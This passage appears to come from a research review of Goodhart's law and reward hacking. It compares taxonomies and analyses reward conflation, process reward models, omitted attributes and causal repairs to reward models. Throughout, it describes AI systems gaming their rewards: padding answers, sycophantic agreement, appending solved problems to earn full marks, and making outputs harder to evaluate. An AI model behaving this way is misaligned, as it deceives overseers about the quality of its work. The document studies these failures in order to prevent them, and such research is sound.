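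Recent authors haven't settled on a usage. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) classifies a chatbot that has learned to be agreeable as a case of adversarial Goodhart, with the training signal as the adversary. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* treats reward hacking as a property of the evaluator, not of the agents. The essay *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* notes a similar difficulty in classifying cases where people give way to a powerful person in arguments. The effect feels adversarial if they are deliberately trying to influence that person and regressional if they are not.

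### Manheim on the designer's mistakes

Manheim's account of causal Goodhart varies. In his paper with Garrabrant, he says that it needs no misunderstanding. In his blog post *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, he calls it "always a mistake of understanding". In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he defines it as a failure in which an agent acts on a model that misrepresents causes, and the agent's interventions break the structure that the model relied on.

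The blog post calls the result regressional or extremal Goodhart if someone merely has the wrong causal structure in mind, and causal Goodhart if the action itself changes the causal structure. Its example of causal Goodhart is killing birds to protect crops without considering that the birds also eat pests. The example doesn't separate the two situations very well, since the planner's model was wrong before anyone killed a bird.

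A commenter asked Manheim to confirm that if people misjudge causes and tell an AI to optimise something that turns out badly, the failure is regressional or extremal and "not really causal Goodhart per se". Manheim replied, "Yes on point Number 1, and partly on point number 2." The commenter had asked several questions without numbering them, so Manheim may have been answering a different one, but agreement would fit the post.

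The reply then describes a person who asks an AI for a glass of water. The AI knows that both ordinary and heavy water exist, and serves equal amounts of each. Its causal model may be better than the person's, but the person needed to specify the goal differently.

On this view the stopped cars are a regressional or extremal failure, because the designer misjudged speed and the policy made no mistake about traffic. Krakovna and Kumar also call such cases extremal, though for a different reason. A chatbot that correctly learns that firm wording wins approval would not be a causal failure either, but the dog still would be. Wrong-feature errors would then hardly ever count as causal Goodhart, simply because the designer made the mistake.

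### Structure, function and randomness

Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, written at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, takes nearly the opposite position. Here every Goodhart failure comes from misunderstanding how an intervention, a target and a measure affect one another. The basic diagram is

intervention → target → measure

A mistake about structure means being wrong about what causes what. For example, drug developers long targeted the amyloid plaques found in Alzheimer's disease, but the plaques may only be a symptom. A mistake about function means being right about what causes what but wrong about the effect, as when doctors advised keeping small children away from allergens and so made allergies more likely. A mistake about randomness means misjudging the spread of chance events, for instance by planning for accidents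 as if very severe ones hardly ever happened.

Any of these mistakes can arise because the decision-maker learned the wrong diagram, the world changed afterwards, or the intervention had effects through a route the diagram left out.

The claim that all failures are mistakes is partly true by definition. Mateusz counts a result as a Goodhart failure only if it falls short of expectations and the decision-maker then sees that a different intervention would have been better. Suppose a company knows that raters favour firm wording but trains on their approval anyway, because checking answers costs too much. Approval will still rise faster than correctness. This is a Goodhart effect on Manheim and Garrabrant's account, but it is not a failure by Mateusz's definition if the company expected the result and would do the same again.

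Under this typology, the designer of the merge made a mistake about function. They presumably knew that a stopped car affects both speeds and trip times, but misjudged how the two averages would respond. The chatbot's designer made a mistake about structure by overlooking a causal arrow from wording to approval.

| View of the failure | Cars stopped on the ramp | Confident wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
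| The designer acts, with the system as a tool | Causal | Causal |
| The system responds to the designer's incentive | Cobra effect, filed under adversarial | Cobra effect, filed under adversarial |
| The designer set a goal using a mistaken causal model | Regressional or extremal | Regressional or extremal |
| Every failure is a mistake about the causal diagram | Function | Structure, or no failure if the company expected it |

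Mateusz also translates Garrabrant's four types into these terms. A direct arrow from the intervention to the measure, skipping the target, becomes regressional Goodhart, though other authors call this bypass causal. Mateusz reserves "causal" for getting the structure wrong, for example by choosing an intervention that does not affect the target at all.

### Which disagreements matter

The stopped cars can be called causal Goodhart or a cobra effect, and the difference is only in wording. Both descriptions involve the same causal arrows and allow the same repairs. The designer can reward commute time instead of speed, or forbid cars to stop on the ramp. *AI Finds A Way* calls the first correcting the reward and the second constraining the environment, and concedes that the boundary between them is fuzzy. The adversarial label, "cobra effect", would matter if the system had aims apart from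 its reward, because correcting the reward would leave those aims in place.

An agent's forecasts can reveal a causal mistake if only the designer has made it. A planner with an accurate model of traffic would forecast long commutes if asked about them, even while it maximised speed. DQN, by contrast, estimates that a faked high reading is as promising as a genuine one. Manheim argues in his blog post that penalising an agent's impact won't fix causal mistakes, since the agent would estimate its impact with the same faulty model.

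If the agent's model is sound, people could ask it how a plan will raise the proxy. A commenter on the post gives the example of an AI that plans to raise happiness scores on an online questionnaire by hacking it. Someone who knew nothing about hacking could still see that the plan bypasses happiness. Manheim objects that people often don't understand a domain well enough to judge such explanations.

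One could compare the chatbot's wording with the probability it assigns to its answer. If it writes "certainly" about a wrong answer to which it assigns a 30 per cent chance, the reward for sounding sure is the more likely cause. If it assigns the same answer a 95 per cent chance, the model itself is mistaken, and changing which wording raters prefer may not help. The comparison is imperfect because training on approval could distort the probabilities too.

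It also matters whether the system leaves the measurement intact. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes an agent that shifts effort towards whatever the evaluator checks from one that makes its outputs harder to evaluate. Better evaluation helps against the shift in effort, but the paper conjectures that it may be self-defeating when a capable agent can degrade the evaluation faster than people improve it. Stopped cars do not interfere with a sensor that records trip times, so measuring the right thing should work. The programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment became harder to read after training, so giving the judges more time might help less than expected.

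## Is it safer to reward a means to the goal, or only some of its constituents?

A sensor that records trip times measures something commuters want. When a designer can't measure the goal that directly, they could reward a correlate, a means, or only some of the goal's constituents. A means is a feature that causes the goal without being part of it, such as checking sources before answering. Pan and colleagues' pandemic reward covered only some constituents, since it counted health and the economy but not political cost.

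Rewarding a means to the goal can fail, even though it seems safe from causal Goodhart because raising a cause of the goal should raise the goal too. For example, a chatbot that earned a point for every source it checked could keep checking sources and never answer.

### Getting paid for being nearly there

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study rewards that treat progress towards a goal as worth having in itself. They distinguish a state's reward, which is what the designer gains while the system is in that state, from its value, which is everything the designer can expect to gain from then on if the system acts as well as possible. In chess, for example, players protect the queen only because it helps them win, so a position with a safe queen has no reward of its own but may have a high value (Van Roy, *Reward Learning* lecture notes,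 2025).

A proxy r̂ conflates the two if, apart from a change of scale, it is a mixture of the true reward r and the value V:

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V

Here c is a positive constant, k is any constant, and β is the degree of conflation, with 0 < β ≤ 1.

The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where it earns nothing. Suppose each attempt to leave has a 1/30 chance of taking the agent to an instrumental state, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can move to the terminal goal, which earns it 20 points and always leads back to the common state. The agent can stay in either of the other two states indefinitely.

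A full cycle takes 32 steps on average, 30 of them in the common state, and earns 19 points. Suppose the proxy is correct except at the instrumental state, where it adds 1 point instead of subtracting 1.

| Policy | Average proxy reward per step | Average true reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep completing the cycle | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Go to the instrumental state and stay | 1 | −1 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |

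An agent that maximises the proxy stops one step short of the goal and stays there. Its true average is −1, the worst any policy can get here.

The error in the proxy is fairly small. An agent at the instrumental state will earn 19 points over the next two steps, compared with about 1.2 for two average steps, so the state's value is 17.8 points above the common state's. Relative to that difference, a proxy reward of 1 corresponds to a β of only about 0.11. The cycle would still have been the best policy with a β below about 0.09.

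Marklund and colleagues' main theorem is that any degree of conflation leads to this worst outcome if the terminal reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough. Their proof uses a terminal reward above 9/β² and a chance below β/3. For the β in this example, that would mean a reward of about 800, so their conditions are much stricter than necessary. But the environment in which conflation is disastrous depends on the degree of conflation, so a slight error may do no harm in a given environment. If the chance of leaving the common state were 1/15, the cycle would earn 1.24 per step on the same proxy and the agent would keep completing it.

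Marklund and colleagues expect the problem in other environments where some states offer high reward but the agent cannot visit them often, and other states have high value and are easy to visit often but earn well below the average reward. They have proved the result only for the three-state example, and they say that real rewards are unlikely to fit their definition of conflation exactly.

The designer in this example could have a correct causal diagram. Unlike confident wording, which never leads to correctness, the instrumental state does lead to the goal, and it is the only way there. But the state's value depends on what the agent does next. V is based on the assumption that the agent will move on, and rewarding the agent for V removes its reason to do so.

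### How human choices produce the error

Designers often reward means on purpose, because an agent learns faster from frequent small rewards than from a rare large one. A system that learns its reward from people's choices can also end up rewarding means by accident. In Marklund and colleagues' example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health. An assistant that concludes she likes the taste will cook more vegetables, when it should look for a healthier ice cream.

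The common method shows people two short clips of behaviour and assumes they prefer the one that contains more reward. Suppose they actually judge each clip by its reward plus the value of its final position. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the method learns V plus a constant if each comparison is between two single steps from the same state and the comparisons connect all the states. In the three-state example, staying at the instrumental state would then earn 17.8 points per step, and completing the cycle only about 1.2. Longer clips contain more actual reward, so the method would learn a mixture of reward and value.

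This result depends on how people judge. Van Roy describes a model of choice that includes both reward and value, so a system can learn them separately from the same data. Raters might also judge how good each action was compared with the best one available. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues noted in 2024 that using this comparison as the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but in their experiments agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated it.

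The best real example comes from a 2018 study in which Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key, but one agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A video of the run shows the learned reward going up as the agent climbs. Marklund and colleagues take this as a sign of conflation, although nobody measured β. They also mention a 1998 experiment in which an agent steering a simulated bicycle earned reward for getting closer to its destination and learned to ride in circles.

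### Rewarding the steps of an argument

Language model developers reward a means when they use a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Good steps normally help produce a right answer.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, used such a scorer to train models to solve mathematics problems. The usual method adds up the scores of the steps. Their scorer gave high scores to the opening steps, where the model thinks about how to approach the problem, and low scores to mistakes in the working. The model learned to write the thinking and skip the solution. This resembles waiting at the instrumental state, though the model also skipped the solution because doing so avoided the risk of losing points for mistakes.

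Other researchers have seen models inflate the number of steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a solution that grew from 19 steps to 39 during training as the model split simple arithmetic into several calculations. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that earned reward for matching human critiques began repeating identical ones. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. These are reports of individual training runs that went wrong, so they don't show how often the problem occurs. Inaccurate scorers are also partly responsible. *ScalePRM* found that a model could get full marks by adding a different, already solved problem to the end of a failed attempt.

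Adding unnecessary steps raises a solution's total reward because every step adds to it. Cheng and colleagues got much better results by scoring a solution by its worst step, since extra steps cannot raise the minimum. Their best model also received a small share of rewards for correct final answers. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) had already reported unnecessary steps and reduced them by limiting a solution's total reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) instead subtracts 0.3 points when a model repeats itself without reaching the answer.

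In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues found a more general way to reward progress without changing which policy is best. In its simplest form, each state gets a score for how promising it is, and the bonus for a move is the new state's score minus the old one's. The agent earns a bonus when it reaches the instrumental state, so it still learns that it is on the right track. But it earns nothing more by staying there, and the bonuses over a full cycle add up to zero. So rewarding a means is dangerous mainly when the agent can keep collecting the reward without going on to the goal.

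### Rewarding only part of the goal

A reward made only of constituents avoids these problems because increasing a constituent always increases part of what the designer wants. But it can still leave the designer worse off. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves this for a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose reward covers only some of them.

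They assume that the person prefers more of every attribute, and that the robot's reward always rises with the attributes it covers. They also assume that all the attributes draw on limited resources, that each has a lowest possible level, and that the robot keeps going until its reward is as high as possible.

If the world settles into a steady state under these assumptions, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its lowest level. If one were still above that level, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, which would increase its reward. This can happen without the robot misunderstanding anything or tampering with a measurement.

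Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Users' attention and screen space are limited:

utility = A + B + C + D

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designer rewards only A and B. Suppose the system starts at A = B = 2 and C = D = 6, the reward is A + B, and no attribute can go below zero. One path to the highest reward looks like this:

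| Stage | A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare capacity used up | 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Even balance | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest reward | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises and then falls below its starting level, even though the designer wants both rewarded attributes and both increase throughout. A rise and then a fall in utility is therefore not evidence that someone rewarded a correlate.

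The loss stays small here because C and D cannot go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Suppose raising revenue by x lowers well-being by x². Utility then changes by x − x², so raising revenue by 0.5 increases utility by 0.25, but raising it by 10 reduces utility by 90.

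This result depends mostly on the assumption about shared resources. If the robot can keep the omitted attributes exactly as they are, and the reward correctly reflects how much the person values the others, any rise in reward is an equal rise in utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can do well by updating the reward as circumstances change, always including the attributes that matter most relative to the resources they use. This works only if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to keep up. Both approaches require a good idea of what the reward leaves out, which designers often lack.

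### How much does the agent neglect?

Real systems rarely push everything unmeasured to its minimum. Wang and Huang, in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model a more moderate case in which an agent has absorbed some of the designer's aims during training. It divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, with diminishing returns to each. It acts as if each quality had the weight

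measured quality: λr + (1 − λ)w

unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)w

where w is the weight the designer gives that quality, r is its weight in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. Because unmeasured qualities carry less weight, they normally get too little effort, and Wang and Huang prove that the overall result is worse than the ideal.

For example, suppose two qualities are equally important, but the designer measures only one, with a measured weight of 1. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and total effort is 10. The ideal split is 5 each. If λ is 0.5, the agent spends 8 on the measured quality and 2 on the other, and total quality is about 5 per cent below the ideal. If λ is 0.9, it spends 9.9 and 0.1, and the shortfall is about 23 per cent.

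Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium and "not a correctable bug". That sounds more alarming than what they prove, because they compare the agent with an ideal one, and an agent can fall short of the ideal while still being far better than it was before training. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result is more troubling because they compare the outcome with the starting point. Wang and Huang also acknowledge that qualities can support each other. If careful reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence, rewarding accuracy alone will bring some coherence too, although they expect some neglect to remain.

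They argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If each tool has at least one quality to check and each pair adds one more, 10 tools have at least 55 qualities and 100 tools have at least 5,050. A company that checks five qualities per tool would cover up to 91 per cent of them with 10 tools, but only up to about 10 per cent with 100. These percentages count every interaction equally, though, and many of the unchecked ones may hardly matter.

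### Failures that any incomplete reward shares

Some results apply to almost any reward that differs from the goal. A proxy is unhackable if no change of policy can raise it while lowering the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a 2022 theorem by Joar Skalse and colleagues: if policies can vary continuously, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. With a finite list of policies, other unhackable proxies generally exist. The theorem shows that a harmful change of policy is possible, but it doesn't show that training will find one.

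*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed reward for outcomes will produce a catastrophe, unless the reward contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. Less capable agents can produce good outcomes with the same reward. This result assumes that pursuing an arbitrary objective with great skill is far worse than acting at random, which is plausible for a superintelligent system but much less so for a traffic controller. The argument applies whether the reward consists of correlates, means or constituents of the goal.

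Any incomplete reward can make the goal decline through neglect, but proxy gains that are worthless in themselves are characteristic of correlates. Neglect depends on scarcity. If the recommender had unlimited attention and screen space, it could raise revenue and engagement without affecting diversity, and utility would only go up. More resources would not make gains on a correlate valuable. In the two-action model, wording took no effort away from content, and nine of the ten points on the proxy were still worth nothing. Means fall in between, because progress is worth something only if the agent goes on to finish.

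The two problems can occur together. Suppose the recommender's designer did not care about revenue and had included it only because it tended to accompany good engagement. Utility would then be B + C + D, and the same optimisation would roughly halve it, from 14 to 7.1. When revenue was part of the goal, utility fell by only 12 per cent. Rewarding constituents is safer in this example because the gain in revenue counts towards utility and offsets some of the loss from the neglected constituents.

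A designer who accepts this still has to decide what to do about community well-being, which nobody can measure well. If the reward leaves it out, the system may sacrifice it. Adding a correlate, such as survey answers, gives the system a reason to protect well-being, but also a reason to influence the answers directly.

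## Do repairs based on causation work?

Which repairs work is also evidence about why a reward fails. If a system does badly because it can raise a correlate directly, removing the correlate's own effect on the reward should help more than weakening the optimisation. If it does badly because it has drifted into unfamiliar outputs, either keeping it closer to familiar ones or collecting labels for the new ones should help. Researchers have tried all of these repairs with learned reward models, but seldom in the same experiment.

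### How a reward model learns a correlate

A reward model usually learns from pairs of outputs, on the assumption that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is the reward. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Any feature that helps to predict the choices can gain weight, whether or not it influenced them.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this with simulated robot tasks whose true reward they knew. They took a policy that did each task well, made it act randomly between 0% and 100% of the time, and used the true reward to pick the better of two runs. They trained a reward model on 52,326 such comparisons, then used it to train a new policy.

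| Task | Test comparisons the reward model got right | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards were at fault, because each scored the bad policy above the good one. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The true reward doesn't depend on joint speed, but the two were slightly correlated in the training data, so the model learned a small positive weight for speed. Spinning raised joint speed so much that this small weight produced a large reward. When Tien and colleagues made the simplest causal repair, removing joint speed and the other irrelevant features from the reward model's input, the robot did far better.

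A repair based on causation did not help the feeding robot, because its reward model used the wrong form of a relevant feature. In nearly all the runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward a low signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a low absolute distance. A spoon behind the patient's head therefore scores better than one at the mouth. This is an extremal failure, because lowering the signed distance brings the spoon closer to the mouth when it is in front of the face but moves it farther away once it is past the mouth.

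Missing information was even more harmful. When the reward model could not observe the food, success at feeding fell from 97 to 4 per cent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled the food. A policy that could not observe the food either succeeded 99 per cent of the time when it trained on the true reward.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) uses a simulation to show how a reward model can come to give weight to answer length. A hidden variable, the user's engagement, raises both content quality and answer length. People's preferences depend only on content, but the reward model receives length and a noisy score for content. An ordinary regression gives length a weight of about 0.53, although its true effect on preferences is zero.

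Simpler numbers make the reason clearer. Let U be the hidden cause, and let U and each error term e be independent with variance 1:

content C = U + e₁

length L = U + e₂

content score S = C + e₃

preference = 2C

The best-fitting reward is 1.2S + 0.4L. Length has a positive weight because it provides information about content that the noisy score misses. With an exact score, the weight on length would be zero, and with four times the error variance it would rise to 0.73. A reward model should therefore rely most on style where its measure of substance is least accurate.

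Fokoué's repair predicts both the content score and the preference from length, then relates the residuals to each other. In a linear model, this leaves the weight on content unchanged and drops length from the reward. Padding then no longer raises the reward, but only because someone has already decided that length should not count.

| Reward | Correlation with preference in the old data | Change in reward from one unit of padding |
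|---|---|---|
| Best fit: 1.2S + 0.4L | 0.84 | +0.4 |
| Length dropped: 1.2S | 0.82 | 0 |
| Made uncorrelated with length: 1.2S − 0.6L | 0.67 | −0.6 |

The reward that can be exploited by padding is also the most accurate one on the old comparisons. Accuracy on such comparisons is therefore a poor test of a causal repair, and the results of optimising the reward matter more.

### A penalty for depending on the correlate

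Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, want a reward that would stay the same if an answer's length changed and everything else about it did not. Checking this directly takes pairs of answers that differ only in length, which are very hard to write. They settle for a weaker condition, that the reward should be statistically independent of length. Training sorts answers into groups by length and minimises

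preference loss + λ × (sum of MMD between the rewards in each pair of groups)

MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence is necessary but not sufficient for the invariance they want. For example, a reward could favour long answers to easy questions and short answers to hard ones, and still have the same distribution in every length group. Independence is also necessary only under their causal diagram, which has no common cause of length and quality. In the example above, the reward 1.2S ignores length but still correlates with it, because longer answers have better content. Forcing the correlation to zero gives length a negative weight, so an optimiser would increase the reward by shortening answers. Their conditional version of the penalty partly avoids this by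 treating preferred and rejected answers separately, which allows good answers to be longer than bad ones.

They tested the method after reinforcement learning. In one experiment they planted a correlate by adding "Yes, you are right." to the start of 80 per cent of preferred answers and 20 per cent of rejected ones. They then trained a language model with each reward model and drew 50 replies to every test question. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 replies contained the phrase for 92.67 per cent of questions. The figure was 62.64 per cent with the basic penalty and 19.78 per cent with the conditional one.

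The improvement is real but probably smaller than it looks. If a model had a 97 per cent chance of using the phrase in any reply, all 50 replies would contain it for only about 22 per cent of questions. The users in the published template also suggest the correct answer, so a model that agreed with them was right. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty weakens a planted habit, but not that it makes answers more truthful.

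In another experiment, which also measured accuracy, the researchers trained models to classify film reviews using data in which positive reviews always mentioned a particular concept, such as music. The conditional penalty cut the resulting bias by about two thirds on average, but accuracy on reviews that mention the concept fell from 74 to 58 per cent. The basic penalty cut the bias by only about a third but raised accuracy to 88 per cent. Removing more of a correlate's influence therefore did not always achieve more of the goal. On restaurant reviews, both penalties raised accuracy from about 70 per cent to above 97.

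### Edited pairs and split representations

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, change the training data instead. Their method, CROME, uses a language model to list what makes an answer to a given question good, such as factual accuracy or relevance, and then to rewrite answers so that one of these attributes is better or worse. CROME labels the better version as preferred. It also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. For example, neither of two answers about Roman history helps someone who asked about baking bread, so any difference in their rewards must come from something other than relevance or correctness.

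CROME raised one model's accuracy on a standard test of reward models from 81.2 to 87.8 per cent, with most of the gain in safety and reasoning. It also did better on reworded versions of the test that kept its meaning. In a best-of-n test judged by GPT-4, each reward model picked from 4 replies, and CROME's choice won 28 per cent of comparisons with the ordinary model's choice and lost 14 per cent. With 32 replies, it won 45 per cent and lost 22 per cent.

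CROME won about 67 per cent of the time at both sizes, excluding ties. If the repair had closed a loophole that harder optimisation exploits, its advantage should have grown with the number of replies. Perhaps 32 replies are too few to reach such a loophole. CROME's published tests don't include reinforcement learning, which can optimise a correlate much further. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) also relies on accuracy and best-of-n to assess a related repair.

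*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) introduces CausalRM, which changes the reward model's internal structure. A language model turns the question and answer into a list of numbers. An encoder splits this list into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and only the causal part determines the reward. Another component is trained to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. A further component is trained to rebuild the original list from both parts, so that the encoder can't throw information away.

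Despite the names, this procedure does not identify causes. If people tend to prefer longer answers, length helps to predict their choices, so the training objective favors encoding it in the "causal" part, which is used to compute the reward. Limiting how much information that part can hold may remove weak correlates, but a strong one should remain.

The results are better than this objection would suggest. In an experiment that measured only accuracy, Yang and colleagues added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 per cent of preferred training answers and 20 per cent of rejected ones. On test data where the phrase appeared at random, this lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7.

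They also trained language models on the rewards and checked the models' answers to mathematics problems. This is the strongest evidence for any of the three repairs because it doesn't depend on a judge's preferences.

| Reward model | Its accuracy on preference pairs | Correct answers after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 66.9% |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% |
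| InfoRM, an earlier repair | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| GoalRM, an earlier repair | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM was less than two points worse than the ordinary model at predicting preferences, but the system trained on it did almost 20 points worse. This is a good reason to discount repairs tested only on how well they predict preferences. CausalRM's advantage over GoalRM, which has no causal factorisation, is small enough that better representations in general might explain much of CausalRM's success.

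### Are causal repairs better than weaker optimisation?

These results show that causal repairs can help, but the causal account also predicts that they should help more than optimising less, and none of the three main experiments settles whether they do. Wang and colleagues' penalty on length gave better results than a simpler deduction for long answers, but both act on the correlate. In the mathematics experiment, correct answers declined during training on the other rewards while the predicted reward rose, so stopping earlier would have closed some of the gap, though the final scores don't show how much.

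Studies of weaker optimisation give mixed results. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It limited the damage but did not improve the score at any given distance from the original model. Tien and colleagues tried four strengths of penalty for leaving the situations in the training data, and the robot did even worse. The penalty came from a network that they trained beforehand and never updated, and the policy apparently learned to exploit that network too. In the traffic simulator, by contrast, a penalty for departing from human-like driving recovered most of the possible gain.

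The difference makes sense if the traffic proxy was useful near ordinary driving and the robot's joint speed was useless everywhere. Comparing the studies supports the causal account of the spinning arm, but their tasks and penalties differ too much for the comparison to test it.

### Fresh labels on the system's own outputs

Developers often alternate between training a system and collecting new preferences on what it now produces. Gao and colleagues derive what this should achieve from their formula for reinforcement learning. Suppose the system covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay constant and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), so the final gold score is

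R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Relabelling therefore adds βd ln k to the score. This offsets the β term, which they attribute mainly to extremal Goodhart, but leaves the α term, which contains the regressional part, unchanged. They point out that the formula can't hold for every k, because it implies that the best score attainable in k rounds is k times the best score from one.

The causal account suggests that relabelling can reduce causal failures, whereas Gao and colleagues expect these failures to look much like regressional ones, which implies that relabelling would leave them in place. Suppose optimisation pads answers by random amounts with variance 9, unrelated to content. In the example with S and L, a reward model fitted to the padded answers gives length a weight of only 0.06, down from 0.4, because length is now a poor predictor of content. The weight falls only if the padding varies.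 Adding the same 200 words to every answer doesn't change the differences within each pair, so the weight stays at 0.4.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model supplying the labels. After one round, the gold score fell below zero at high KL divergence. After four, it stayed positive, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Keeping all the old comparisons worked best, but using only the newest ones also helped a great deal, so the benefit came partly from which outputs were labelled and not just from how many. Gains faded after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

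These results fit both the extremal account and a correlate that fresh labels have partly exposed. Wolf and colleagues did not track the weight on any particular feature, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) improved the final system without new labels by giving more weight to the existing comparisons that most resembled its current outputs. At least part of the usual failure must therefore come from the shift in outputs.

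The most direct test of the causal prediction contradicted it, though Tien and colleagues call their experiment preliminary. They repeated the cycle 50 times, each time adding comparisons that involved 10 runs of the latest policy. The labels came from the true reward, so they should have exposed the useless features, but the policy still did badly. This may be because Tien and colleagues kept adjusting the same policy and reward model. Wolf and colleagues found that a policy that had already overoptimised was hard to fix, and they got the most reliable results by restarting from the original model each round.

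*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tracked a particular bias. Early rounds amplified it until nearly every output had it, and later rounds reduced the amplification but also lowered quality somewhat. By then, both answers in most new pairs had the bias, so the new data contained fewer cases where only the preferred answer had it. The labels therefore weakened the correlation between having the bias and being preferred, but they did not show that biased answers were no better.

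### Someone has to say what is spurious

Wang and colleagues' penalty requires a person to name the correlate in advance. CROME doesn't, but it still depends on a language model to name the attributes that count as quality. If the language model lists "authoritative tone" as one of them, CROME will teach the reward model to value it.

Removing one correlate can also increase a reward model's reliance on another. Suppose bullet points have the same relation to the hidden cause as length does. A reward model that uses both gives each a weight of 0.29, and if a developer removes length, the weight on bullet points rises to 0.4. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that repairing a single bias redirects optimisation in this way when several correlates carry information about quality.

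Length is not always spurious, either. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier work in which two methods of removing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people wanted the longer answer. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a correction based only on length improved accuracy on hard comparisons but lost much more accuracy on easy and unfamiliar ones than a method that adjusted the training data more selectively. The length correction was not tuned for its own best performance, so this result may overstate the loss.

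Even careful experiments may not separate length from quality. *JudgmentBench* (2026) asked people to judge pairs in which the better output was also the longer one 99.3 per cent of the time, then had them judge new versions with the lengths reversed. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't isolate length bias, because longer outputs may contain more useful analysis and rewriting to a word count can change quality. *One Bias After Another* (2026) therefore sets a narrower target. It allows length to affect the reward in general, but extra words alone should not make the difference when correctness is held fixed.

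Confidence needs a similar qualification. "It was certainly 1848" is a better answer than "it may have been 1848" if the writer has good grounds for certainty. A reward that ignored tone would discard information about how sure the writer is, whereas one that scored stated confidence against accuracy would use it.

Repairs are hardest when the judge likes the correlate for its own sake. If raters add half a point per unit of length, fresh labels on the padded answers described earlier will give length a weight of about 0.56, and even far more varied padding would never bring the weight below 0.5. CausalRM would likely keep length as a feature too, because it does predict what the raters choose. A penalty on the correlate itself can still remove its influence, because the penalty doesn't depend on why the raters like it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies such a penalty to agreement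 with false claims. Developers often can't remove the bias from the preference data, so the method lowers the reward for agreeing just enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. This requires a reliable detector of agreement, and the model may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.
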